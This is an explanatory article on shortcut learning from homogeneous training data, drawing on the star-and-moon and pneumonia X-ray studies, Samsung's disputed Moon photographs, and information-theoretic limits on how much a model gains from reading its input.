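# Shortcut learning from homogeneous training data: how a model comes to reproduce one memorised pattern

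## What shortcut learning is and how uniform data causes it

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model learns a different rule from the one its makers intended. This rule, called a shortcut, gives right answers in training and in ordinary tests but wrong answers when conditions change. Shortcuts are likely when the training data is homogeneous, meaning that the inputs, the answers, or the pairings between them vary little, because many different rules give the same answers on such data. At the extreme, a model returns one learned output whatever the input. A well-known possible example is the Samsung phone camera that added lunar detail to a deliberately blurred picture of the Moon.

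### Training, loss and the ordinary test

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. To train it, engineers feed it examples for which they already have the right answer, such as photographs labelled with the name of the animal shown. A formula called the loss function measures the gap between the network's output and the right answer as a single number, the loss. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss slightly, and the cycle repeats many times. This process doesn't check how the network arrives at its answers, so it can reinforce any rule that lowers the loss.

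A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will do well on new cases, since a large enough network can memorise the examples. Researchers therefore set some examples aside at random before training and use them as a test set. Because the split is random, the two sets come from the same distribution, and any accidental regularity in the training set also appears in the test set. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write the assumption that the distributions match as $P_{train}(X,Y) = P_{test}(X,Y)$, where X is the inputs and Y is the answers. When the two distributions differ, the test is out-of-distribution, meaning it contains inputs of a kind that was absent or rare in training.

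### Rules that pass the test and rules that people meant

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard account of the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position rather than shape.

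They sort all the possible rules for a task like this by how many hurdles each one clears.

| Kind of rule | Training set | Ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | "star" whenever a pixel is white |
| Overfitting rule | passes | fails | fails | a list of the training pictures with their answers |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails | position, or the number of white pixels |
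| Intended rule | passes | passes | passes | shape |

Position, pixel count (the moons were smaller) and shape all fit the training pictures, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network could not infer from those pictures which of them people intended it to use. Training that produces a shortcut has still worked as designed, because it was built only to find a rule with a low loss. Which of several equally well-fitting rules a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions over others. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in a picture, could not have used position in this task. Networks also tend to rely on whichever feature is easier to learn, as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for one small network on an artificial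 task.

In a standard example from outside the laboratory, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-recognition service for their paper *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for cows on a beach. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model can identify them almost as well by detecting grass as by detecting cows. Three photographs only illustrate the problem, but the same paper also reports a proper experiment, described below.

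The pneumonia example is based on much more data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored their networks by AUC, the chance that a system ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from the third, in Indiana. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays at all, reached 0.861 on the Mount Sinai and NIH test.

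One clue to which hospital an X-ray came from was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, visible in the corner of the image. Zech and colleagues saw the token activate a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital. Even that network did not need the token, since on average 36 of 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Removing the tokens would probably not have removed the shortcut, although retellings tend to present the token as the whole explanation.

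### Core features, spurious features and memorisation

A core feature, like the shape of the animal, is a property of the input that determines the right answer. A spurious feature, like the grass, correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A model has learned a shortcut when its answers depend on a spurious feature.

The looser definition above covers every case discussed here, but stricter ones exist. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits an input into $z_{core}$ and $z_{spurious}$. In training, $z_{spurious}$ carries information about the answer $y$ that $z_{core}$ lacks, but in deployment it carries none. This fits the pneumonia case, where the lungs on an X-ray often leave the diagnosis uncertain and the hospital's pneumonia rate reduces that uncertainty. It does not fit the stars and moons case, where the network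 used position even though shape already determined the answer and position added no information in training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note that the field still has no single formal definition and list three in use: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature with no causal link to the answer, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can disrupt.

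Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is spurious. If the task were to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious. The same survey separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Better sampling can remove the correlation with the signature, but not the one with water.

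Memorisation means reproducing training examples or their answers instead of applying a rule that extends to new cases. It differs from a shortcut, but it can stop a model from abandoning one. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) built an artificial dataset that they describe in terms of cows and camels. The background matched the animal in 90% of training examples and gave a stronger signal than the animal did, so the model learned the background first. This rule got one example in ten wrong, so the loss stayed above zero and the model eventually shifted to the animal. The researchers then added random details unique to each example, which let the model identify each exception and memorise its answer. The loss fell to zero while the model still relied on the background, so training no longer pushed it towards the animal, and it classified new examples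 by their background.

### The wrong part of the input, or almost none of it

The models described so far all use their input but rely on the wrong part of it. Homogeneous data can also produce a model that uses hardly any of its input and returns a template, a fixed or nearly fixed output for many different inputs. The two failures differ only in degree, although the output still changes with the input in the first and barely changes in the second.

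The template is the limiting case of a shortcut because it exploits a regularity of the whole dataset and uses no feature of any particular input. The star-and-moon network used the position of a shape, and the trivial pneumonia rule used only the name of the hospital, which had two possible values. A rule that uses nothing from the input can only give the same answer every time. If every answer in the training data is the same, this rule has a training loss of zero and a perfect score on the ordinary test, but it fails on the first case with a different answer. This matches the profile of a shortcut in the table above.

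Current models that take both pictures and text show several stages of this. *ASTERISM* (2026) tested 23 open-source models on questions about several images at once. When a question needed more than one image, most of the wrong answers repeated an answer that the same model gave from a single image. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 questions about images with no image attached. The model was more accurate when the researchers simply asked the question than when they said the image was missing and told it to guess, which suggests that it was using patterns in the questions. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports the result closest to the template. It removed the images from 13 tasks and found that many of the scores that held up came from models giving one constant answer that happened to match the most frequent label. These tests show that a constant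 answer can earn marks and that models fall back on one when the picture is missing, but a model may still use a picture when it has one.

### Three ways for data to be uniform

Training data can lack variety in its inputs, in its answers, or in how the two go together:

- Inputs: a wildlife camera bolted to one spot photographs every animal against the same background.
- Answers: every sharp photograph of the full Moon from Earth has the same face in it.
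- Pairings: the cows are nearly always on grass and the camels nearly always on sand.

When training inputs are uniform, training does little to determine how the model behaves outside their narrow range. Beery and colleagues measured the effect with 20 wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier got 19% of images wrong at locations it had trained on and 41% wrong at new ones, although the species and region were the same. Cropping each picture to the animal removed most of the background and lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

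Uniform answers make the constant rule cheap. On the NIH X-rays, "no pneumonia" is right almost 99 times in 100.

Uniform pairings are the hardest to notice, because the inputs and the answers can each be varied. They also offer the best evidence of cause and effect, since an experimenter can change the pairing and leave the rest alone. Zech and colleagues did this with groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

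Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found the same pattern with a feature that people can hardly see. They recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, using 22 different JPEG settings, and varied how often a picture received the setting assigned to its class. A weak link between setting and class did no noticeable harm. As the link grew stronger, accuracy fell on the original test photographs and rose on test photographs with the same link. The natural links between compression and content in ImageNet are weak by comparison, so the size of the effect in the experiment is a poor guide to ordinary use. The direction of the effect is clear, though, and collecting more photographs with the same pairing would not reverse it.

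### Neighbouring failures

Ordinary overfitting shows up on the ordinary test, whereas a shortcut passes it. Zech and colleagues stress this difference, since all their scores come from X-rays kept out of training. Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces too few kinds of output compared with its training data, and it can happen even when that data is varied. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four language models. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of them, but in only about 4% of the stories in one model's later training stages. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define model collapse as the decline of generative models over successive rounds of training on AI-made data, whereas a shortcut can arise from data that no AI has touched. The two subjects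 overlap when training data loses variety. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) traces the decline in image generators to falling variety in the synthetic pictures, which drives the models from producing new images towards copying the ones they trained on.

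## Samsung's Moon photographs and the Moon's unchanging face

In 2020 Samsung introduced "Space Zoom", which magnifies up to 100 times, on the Galaxy S20 Ultra. It has advertised its top phones with sharp pictures of the Moon ever since, and people soon doubted that such a small lens and sensor could capture so much detail. In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested this by using a Galaxy phone to photograph an image of the Moon that had almost no detail.

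### The blurred Moon on the monitor

Daring Fireball's *Reddit Post Seemingly Proves That Samsung's Galaxy S-Series 'Moon Photos' Are Fake* (2023) describes a test that is simple enough to repeat at home. The Reddit user ibreakphotos shrank a high-resolution picture of the Moon to 170 by 170 pixels and applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. They enlarged the result on a monitor, turned off the lights and photographed the screen from across the room with a Samsung phone. The resulting photo showed sharp craters.

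Shrinking the picture mattered more than blurring it. Software can partly reverse a blur, and one commenter at Hackaday (2023) suggested that the phone had done so. Another replied that the shrinking had already removed the detail. The Moon is 3,474 km across, so each pixel in the 170-pixel-wide picture covered at least 20 km of its surface, and no processing of that picture alone could recover a smaller crater. Phones often gain detail by combining several frames, but that could not help here. A commenter under MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) pointed out that the picture on the monitor was permanently blurred, so every frame had the same blur. The craters must have come from something already stored in the phone.

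### The half Moon, the grey square and the white patches

ibreakphotos then put two blurred Moons side by side, one whole and one cut in half. The phone added detail to the whole one and left the half blurred, according to HotHardware's *Are Samsung's Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?* This rules out a general sharpening routine, which would have treated both alike. The software must first detect a Moon and then apply processing reserved for it. HotHardware concluded that the phone lays a stored picture over the disc, but a neural network that runs only on detected Moons would give the same result.

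The most informative test used a plain grey square pasted onto the blurred disc. Android Authority's *Daily Authority* (2023) reports that the phone added lunar detail to the square. The square had no detail of its own, so the phone cannot merely have been bringing out what survived the blur. According to a Hackaday reader, a grey square in the black sky beside the Moon stayed plain, so the phone was not adding texture to grey patches in general. The reports describe the added detail only as Moon-like, so they do not establish whether the phone drew the particular craters that belong at that spot, which would be evidence of a memorised map, or generic lunar texture.

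ibreakphotos also clipped the highlights, which means turning the brightest areas pure white. These areas are as empty as the grey square, and MacRumors reports that the phone still returned considerably more detail than the source contained. A Hackaday reader used the clipped picture to argue against an overlay. If the phone pasted in a stored photograph, the reader reasoned, the clipped Moon should have come out at least as well as the unclipped one. That is a good argument against a fixed picture. It doesn't count against a network that combines the input with what it has learned, because a worse input would then give a worse output.

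### Attempts to repeat the test

Other people got mixed results. PhoneArena's *Concluded* reports that photographing the same blurred picture at 20x zoom produced something that looked even less like the Moon. From further back, at about 50x, the phone produced a full disc with craters. Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* reports that its reviewer and more than half a dozen colleagues also tried the original picture and got, at best, a slightly less blurry blob. It suggests that the software version, the monitor or the light in the room might explain the difference.

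Studio Pointer*, which ran a much wider set of trials, also had little success at first. Its results improved in a dark room, at maximum zoom and with the rest of the screen masked. A printed Moon worked once the studio lit it from behind. These results suggest a detector tuned to a bright disc on a black background. If so, the failed attempts probably never triggered the Moon processing, so they provide little evidence of what it does.

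The studio also tried stranger targets. When it photographed a blurry, unrealistic Moon projected by a toy torch, the phone produced a much more realistic one. The phone added a dimpled pattern like a golf ball's to extremely blurred discs and to some home-made Moons of backlit plexiglass. It added no new texture to satellite pictures of the Earth, which came out looking watery. The studio did not name the phone model or count its successes and failures, so these trials illustrate the behaviour but do not measure it. The golf-ball pattern came from neither the target nor the real Moon. The network may produce it when it has detected a Moon but cannot match the blur to any particular part of one.

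### Samsung's explanation

Samsung (2023) published an English account of the process on 15 March, a few days after the Reddit post. It describes these steps:

1. A neural network, trained on images of the Moon as seen from Earth, from full to crescent, finds the Moon in the frame and marks its area with a box.
2. The camera lowers the brightness so that the disc is not overexposed, which also darkens the sky around it. It holds focus on the Moon, and a feature called Zoom Lock counteracts shaking hands.
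3. When the user presses the button, the software checks again whether to apply the Moon processing.
4. The camera combines more than ten frames, taken at 25x zoom or higher, into one image with less noise.
5. A "detail enhancement engine" based on deep learning removes the remaining noise and enhances the details.

The 25x threshold fits what PhoneArena's reviewer saw. The recognition and the enhancement engine are part of Scene Optimizer, a setting users can switch off.

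Samsung adds that the camera will not properly recognise the Moon if it is behind clouds or shows its far side. Nobody on Earth can photograph the far side directly, so the second limit does not affect users, but it suggests that the detector learned the markings of the near side, with its large dark plains, instead of the general appearance of a cratered ball. A later Samsung support page, updated in April 2024, keeps the warning about clouds but omits the one about the far side.

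Only the last step can explain craters on a blurred picture. The Verge's report, reprinted by BusinessGhana as *Samsung responds to fake Moon controversy*, describes a Samsung flow chart in which the engine is a convolutional network whose result is compared with a "Reference with high resolution". The chart seems to show training, since engineers commonly train such a network by degrading sharp photographs and adjusting the network until its output matches the originals. If the originals are photographs of the Moon, they all show the same face, so a network can lower its loss by learning that face and supplying it whenever the input is unclear. How much a model should rely on such a prior, meaning what it has learned before it receives the input, depends on how much detail the blur has removed.

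Samsung denies pasting anything in, and told the photography site PetaPixel that the process "does not apply any image overlaying to the photo" (*Samsung Explains the Tech Behind its 'Faked' Moon Photos*, 2023). Two years earlier, it had argued to the technology magazine Input that if the phone applied textures, a confused detector would give similar objects the same texture. That is a sensible test, and the lunar texture on the grey square and the toy's projection is very much what you would expect from a phone that does apply textures. The denial can still be literally true, because a network can store the look of the Moon in its parameters (weights) without any image file to overlay. Samsung ended its 2023 account by saying it is working to reduce confusion between the real Moon and a picture of it. This amounts to admitting that the monitor fooled the detector, but it leaves open where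 the craters came from.

### Why photographs of the Moon are so alike

The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the Earth, about 27.3 days, so it always keeps roughly the same side towards us. Astronomers call this tidal locking. The Earth's gravity pulls harder on the Moon's near side than on its far side, which stretches the Moon slightly along the line between them. The young Moon spun faster, and its rotation kept carrying the resulting bulges off that line. The Earth's pull on the displaced bulges slowed the Moon's spin until it matched the orbit.

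Distance removes another source of variety. A photographer can walk around a tree or a building and see a new side of it. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so even a trip across the world changes the angle of view by no more than a couple of degrees. It also has no weather, and its surface doesn't visibly change in a human lifetime at the scale a phone can capture. Some things do still vary:

| What varies | By how much | Cause |
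|---|---|---|
| Phase | new to full and back in 29.5 days | the changing direction of sunlight |
| Tilt in the frame | roughly 100° between moonrise and moonset at 40° latitude | the Earth's rotation and the observer's position |
| Apparent width | 29.4 to 33.5 arcminutes, a difference of about 14% | the Moon's elliptical orbit |
| Libration | up to about 8° east or west and 7° north or south | uneven orbital speed and a tilted axis |

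Libration is a slow apparent rocking of the Moon. The Moon spins at a steady rate but its orbital speed varies, so observers see a little further around one edge and then the other. The tilt of its axis also brings each pole into view in turn. Over time, 59% of the surface becomes visible from Earth. The effect in a single photograph is small. An 8° turn moves a crater at the centre of the disc by about 7% of the disc's width.

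A network could therefore draw a convincing Moon from just the position, size and tilt of the disc, the direction of the light and a small correction for libration. The dark plains remain visible as smudges after a good deal of blurring, and these are enough to determine the tilt. The network can learn to fit a nearly fixed template to the smudges, with almost all of the fine detail coming from training. The template must vary somewhat because the shadows of craters lengthen and shorten with the phase. Thousands of training photographs could still show only one face of the Moon. A Hackaday reader noted that a phone could even work out the phase and orientation from the date and its GPS position, without using the camera.

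### Why a real Moon cannot settle the question

When the camera is pointed at the real Moon, the template is correct. The photograph would show the same craters in the same places whether the camera captured them or added them from the template, so comparing it with the real Moon, however carefully, cannot reveal which happened.

Input's 2021 investigation shows how convincing such a comparison can be. Its reviewer photographed the Moon with a Galaxy S21 Ultra and with a Sony camera and lens worth $4,800. When he overlaid the pictures, the surfaces matched almost perfectly, and he concluded that the phone's pictures were "most definitely not fake". He argued that a pasted Moon would have required extremely precise measurements to line up. But a network can take the alignment from the smudges in the frame, and a correct template would match the Sony picture just as well. The phone's picture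 was also sharper, which some Hackaday readers took as proof of added detail. The sharpness suggests added detail but doesn't prove it, because the Sony had trouble holding focus that night.

An informative test needs a counterfactual input, which is a familiar input altered so that the usual answer is wrong. The grey square works this way because a faithful camera would leave it blank, while a camera that relies on a template would fill it in. Likewise, the star-and-moon network of Geirhos and colleagues failed only once the shapes moved. The real Moon is harder to test because ordinary users can't alter its surface.

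Input's reviewer photographed a clove of garlic and a Moon on his monitor, and a friend photographed a ping-pong ball. The phone added no texture to any of the photos. This rules out a program that puts craters on every pale round object, but it doesn't show what happens after the phone has detected a Moon. The later trials also suggest that his monitor test may have failed because of the lighting.

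The Moon occasionally looks different from usual. One Hackaday reader proposed photographing it as the International Space Station passes in front. On Samsung's forum, a Galaxy owner posting as SandeepPoddar (2022) complained that processing had removed the colour from a strikingly red Moon at both 30x and 100x zoom. A wrong colour balance could do the same, so a single complaint proves little, but a system that has learned what the Moon usually looks like would be expected to make this kind of error.

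For most users, a template that matches the Moon does no harm. It becomes a problem if the Moon changes, because the template would leave out or smooth over a new mark. In a medical scan, such a mark could be the reason for taking the picture.

### What remains unproven, and what counts as fake

Samsung has not published the engine's weights or its training data, so memorisation is an inference from the phone's behaviour, though the alternative explanations are weaker. For Input's investigation, Max Weinbach of the website Android Police searched the files of Samsung's camera app and found no Moon pictures or maps. He found a function with "SetMoonWeight" in its name, in a super-resolution library from the software company ArcSoft, and guessed that it belonged to an algorithm trained specifically for the Moon. Samsung declined to discuss the third-party software. The search makes a stored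 photograph unlikely, but it couldn't have detected Moon detail memorised in a network's weights.

SamMobile, which covers Samsung products, defended the company by pointing to a photographer who had used manual settings to take decent pictures of the Moon with an iPhone 14 Pro and a OnePlus 11. This is a fair point about exposure, because the full Moon is sunlit rock and a camera set for a night scene turns it into a white ball. Input's reviewer got that result with Scene Optimizer switched off. So some of the improvement from switching it on comes from correct exposure, but correct exposure can't add texture to a grey square.

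The best explanation is that a network learned from photographs of the Moon and adds lunar texture from its weights. It is less clear how much detail the network memorised. The close match with the Sony picture could mean that it memorised a detailed map of the near side, or that it kept the real large-scale features and added generic roughness between them. None of the published tests pasted a crater from one part of the Moon onto another and then blurred the picture, which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

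Much of the argument in 2023 was about the word "fake". Input's reviewer had reserved it for pictures with separate imagery added, and treated sharpening and exposure as correction. A trained network fits neither category neatly, because it adds no second photograph but does add detail learned from other photographs. PhoneArena's reviewer accepted that the results were fake as photographs but not as processed images, and thought Samsung had nothing to apologise for. Pixel Envy's *Moon Zoom Questions* goes further and calls enhanced versus generated increasingly "a distinction without a difference". *A noise-free moon* (Treccani, 2024) places the case in a longer history of cameras removing unwanted marks, including automatic red-eye correction.

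The distinction matters to anyone who uses a photograph as evidence. They need to know whether the detail would have changed if the scene had changed, and for the grey square it did not.

### High zoom since 2025

Phone makers now describe generated detail much more openly. For zoom of up to 100x, Google's Pixel 10 Pro, released in August 2025, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. According to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, updated in March 2026, the model works from the shapes and colours present and "fills in the rest of the missing information". Google says this includes details the sensor could not physically capture.

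Google's Pro Res Zoom model is applied to many subjects besides the Moon, though not to people, and its mistakes are easier to see. Android Authority found a 100x picture of a passenger jet that looked like a young child's drawing, with one engine detached from its wing. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos with the Pixel 10* compared the phone's picture of the Moon with one taken through a telescope costing more than $2,000, and found the phone's craters convincing but not entirely accurate. A model trained on many subjects may generate realistic craters without putting each one in the right place. If so, a model that had memorised the Moon would produce a more accurate picture of it, though one informal comparison is weak evidence for that.

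The Pixel saves the unprocessed photograph next to the enhanced one, so its owner can check what the model changed. Pixel 10 phones also attach Content Credentials, a secure record of how an image was made that follows the C2PA industry standard. Google (2025) presented the credentials as a step towards more transparency in digital media. A record that software generated part of a picture is useful, but the unprocessed photograph is more helpful for judging a particular crater.

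Samsung still sells the feature. Tom's Guide's *Galaxy S26 cameras* lists "AI-enhanced Space Zoom", again up to 100x, for the Galaxy S26 Ultra, and an article that Samsung sponsored at Digital Camera World names the Moon among the zoom's subjects. Samsung's *How AI Enhances Resolution*, updated in June 2026, lists 12 kinds of subject that the current engine recognises, including hair, teeth, sky and pets, but not the Moon. It doesn't say whether Samsung still processes the Moon separately. A footnote in Samsung's *What are AI Camera Phones?* says that images generated by Galaxy AI, the company's name for its AI features, carry a visible watermark, but it doesn't mention zoom.

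## When ignoring the input is the best prediction

When the answers in the training data are nearly alike, a network that returns the same template for every input already has a low loss, and using the input can lower it only slightly. Such a network may therefore be close to the best solution that its training objective allows. A short calculation shows why, and also shows when a network should rely on its input.

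### The best single answer

Suppose a model must give the same output for every input. The output with the lowest average training loss is the optimal constant solution. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, define it for $N$ training examples with answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a loss function $L$ as

$$f^*_{constant} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

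The inputs do not appear in this formula. The solution depends only on the answers and on the choice of loss.

Squared error is the usual loss when the answer is a number. For any constant $c$, the average of $(y_i - c)^2$ equals the variance of the answers (their average squared distance from their mean) plus $(c - \text{mean})^2$. The variance does not depend on $c$, so the best constant is the mean, and its loss is the variance.

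Classifiers usually train on log loss, also called cross-entropy. The model gives each possible label a probability, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Here the best constant is the list of label frequencies in the training data. If label $k$ has frequency $p_k$ and the model always gives it probability $q_k$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log p_k + \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

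The first sum is the entropy of the labels, $H(Y)$, which measures how unpredictable they are, in bits if the logarithms are base 2. The second sum is never negative and is zero only when every $q_k$ equals $p_k$.

The entropy differs widely between hospitals in the pneumonia data. At the NIH, 1.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, so the best constant prediction is "a 1.2% chance of pneumonia", which has a loss of 0.094 bits per image. At Mount Sinai, where the rate was 34.2%, the best constant prediction has a loss of 0.93 bits per image.

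Squared error compares an output picture with the correct one pixel by pixel, so the best constant output is the average of the correct pictures. Averaging many varied photographs gives a grey blur, but averaging many full Moons, all centred and turned the same way, gives a recognisable Moon. When the correct pictures are this similar, the constant output looks convincing as well as having a low loss.

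### The most that reading the input can gain

A model that does use its input can at best learn the constant that suits each input. Under squared error this is the mean of the answers that go with the input $x$, written $E[Y|X=x]$. The variance of the answers splits exactly into two parts:

$$Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])$$

The term $E[Var(Y|X)]$ is the error that remains when the input is used as well as possible. The constant's error is $Var(Y)$, so using the input can reduce the error by at most $Var(E[Y|X])$. Variances cannot be negative, so $Var(E[Y|X]) \le Var(Y)$.

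*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) defines the value of an input, for any loss, as the loss of the best constant minus the loss of the best prediction that uses the input. Under log loss this is $H(Y) - H(Y|X)$, where $H(Y|X)$ is the average entropy of the answer once the input is known. This difference is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, which cannot exceed $H(Y)$ because $H(Y|X)$ cannot be negative. Even a perfect reader of X-rays could therefore improve on the best constant by at most 0.094 bits per image at the NIH, about a tenth of the limit at Mount Sinai.

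An input improves a prediction only by helping to tell one answer from another, so when the answers hardly differ, even a detailed input can help very little. On the training set, even a network that has memorised every example can beat the best constant prediction by no more than the variance or entropy of the training answers.

*On Experiments* (2025) derives the same result for log loss and adds that processing an input can never raise its mutual information with the answer. Blurring is a kind of processing, so a blurred photograph can never help a predictor more than the sharp one does, and it usually helps less.

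When there are two inputs, the question is what the second adds for a model that already has the first. Under log loss, Jiao and colleagues' measure becomes the conditional mutual information $I(X_2;Y|X_1)$. It obeys a further limit, which Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, apply to robots whose surroundings already give away their instructions:

$$I(X_2;Y|X_1) \le H(X_2|X_1)$$

The second input can add no more information than its entropy given the first. If the first input makes the second predictable, the second adds almost no information in training, even if people meant the model to use it.

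The pneumonia experiment with unequal rates shows how much a spurious input can improve prediction. Two hospitals each supplied half the data, with pneumonia rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, and the entropy of the diagnosis was 0.286 bits. Knowing the hospital lowered it to 0.239 bits, a gain of 0.048. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, knowing the hospital gave no gain. In both cases, the lungs could reduce the entropy much more than the hospital could, but only if a network can learn to read them. With unequal rates, they could reduce it by up to 0.239 bits even after the hospital is known.

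These limits do not predict what a network will do, because long enough training may find even a small gain. Under squared error, the size of the gain also depends on the units. Measuring the answers in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every variance by 10,000 without changing the problem, so the variety in the answers has to be compared with something else, most naturally the noise in the input.

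### A worked example with noise

Suppose a quantity varies around a known mean with variance $t^2$, and each observation of it includes random noise with variance $s^2$. Both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A model sees the observation and has to estimate the true value. Consider estimates of the form

output = mean + $w$ × (observation − mean)

With $w = 0$ the model returns the constant, and with $w = 1$ it copies the observation. A small $w$ makes the estimate fall short of the true distance from the mean, while a large $w$ lets more noise through. The average squared error is the sum of the two effects:

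$$(1-w)^2 t^2 + w^2 s^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2}$$

When the distributions are normal, a more complicated rule cannot have a lower average error, so a larger network could not improve on this one. The weight depends on how much variety there is in training relative to the noise, so the choice of units does not affect it.

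Now let the training data be very uniform, with $t^2 = 0.01$, and let the noise be $s^2 = 1$. The weight on the input is $0.01/1.01$, or about 0.0099. Ignoring the input gives a training error of 0.0100, and using it optimally lowers this only to 0.0099. A network that followed its input more closely, with a weight of one half, would have a training error of about 0.25, some 25 times the error from ignoring the input.

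The narrowly trained model does poorly on unusual cases. If the true value lies one unit from the mean, the model's average squared error is about 0.98, barely better than the 1.00 of a model that ignores the input. A model trained with $t^2 = 1$ gives the observation a weight of one half, and its average squared error on the same case is 0.5. The table shows how these figures change with the variety in the training data when the noise stays at 1.

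| Variety in training ($t^2$) | Weight on the input | Training error of the constant | Lowest possible training error | Error one unit from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The last row shows that more variety in the training data is not always better. A model trained on very spread-out values gives the observation so much weight that it passes on most of the noise, and in this case it does no better than the model in the second row.

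If the noise variance $s^2$ falls to 0.0001, a model with the same narrow training ($t^2 = 0.01$) gives the observation a weight of 0.99. A network that can estimate how degraded its input is may therefore follow a clear picture closely and rely on its prior for an unclear one. The formula does not apply directly to the Moon photographs, because blur is not the same as added noise, but the trade-off is similar, so a clear, ordinary photograph is a poor test of how strong the prior is.

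### How closely a denoiser should follow its input

The example assumes a bell curve for the true values, but the principle does not need one. Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021), in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*, collect a family of related results, including one that they credit to Hatsell and Nolte. For a true value $Y$ with any distribution and an observation $X$ that adds normal noise of variance $s^2$,

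$$\frac{d}{dx}E[Y|X=x] = \frac{Var(Y|X=x)}{s^2}$$

The left side is the sensitivity of the best estimate, or how much the output changes per small change in the observation. The right side is the posterior variance, the uncertainty about the true value that remains after the observation, divided by the noise variance.

After an observation $x$, each candidate value $y$ has a weight proportional to its frequency in training times $e^{-(x-y)^2/2s^2}$. Raising $x$ slightly multiplies each candidate's weight by a factor that grows with $y/s^2$, so weight moves from lower candidates to higher ones. The best estimate is the weighted average of the candidates, so it moves a lot if the remaining candidates are far apart and ignores the change in the input if only one is left.

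In the bell-curve example, the posterior variance is $t^2s^2/(t^2+s^2)$, and dividing it by $s^2$ gives the weight $w$. A case with two possible answers is closer to a choice between templates. Dytso and colleagues consider a true value that is −1 or 1 with equal probability, for which the best estimate is $\tanh(x/s^2)$. With $s^2 = 1$, an observation of 0 leaves both answers equally likely, and the sensitivity is 1. At an observation of 3, the estimate is 0.995 and the sensitivity is about 0.01. Such an estimator uses the input to choose a template and then almost stops responding to it, so the output would still be close to 1 if the true value were 3.

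For an image, the sensitivity becomes a table, called the Jacobian, that gives the effect of each input pixel on each output pixel. The posterior variance becomes a covariance matrix, which also records how the uncertain pixels vary together. *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) uses this form of the identity to study networks that remove noise from images, including some that memorised the few faces they trained on. The paper also shows that the lowest possible error equals the noise variance multiplied by the average total sensitivity, which is the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries. At a given noise level, an ideal denoiser with a very small error must therefore be insensitive to most changes in its input.

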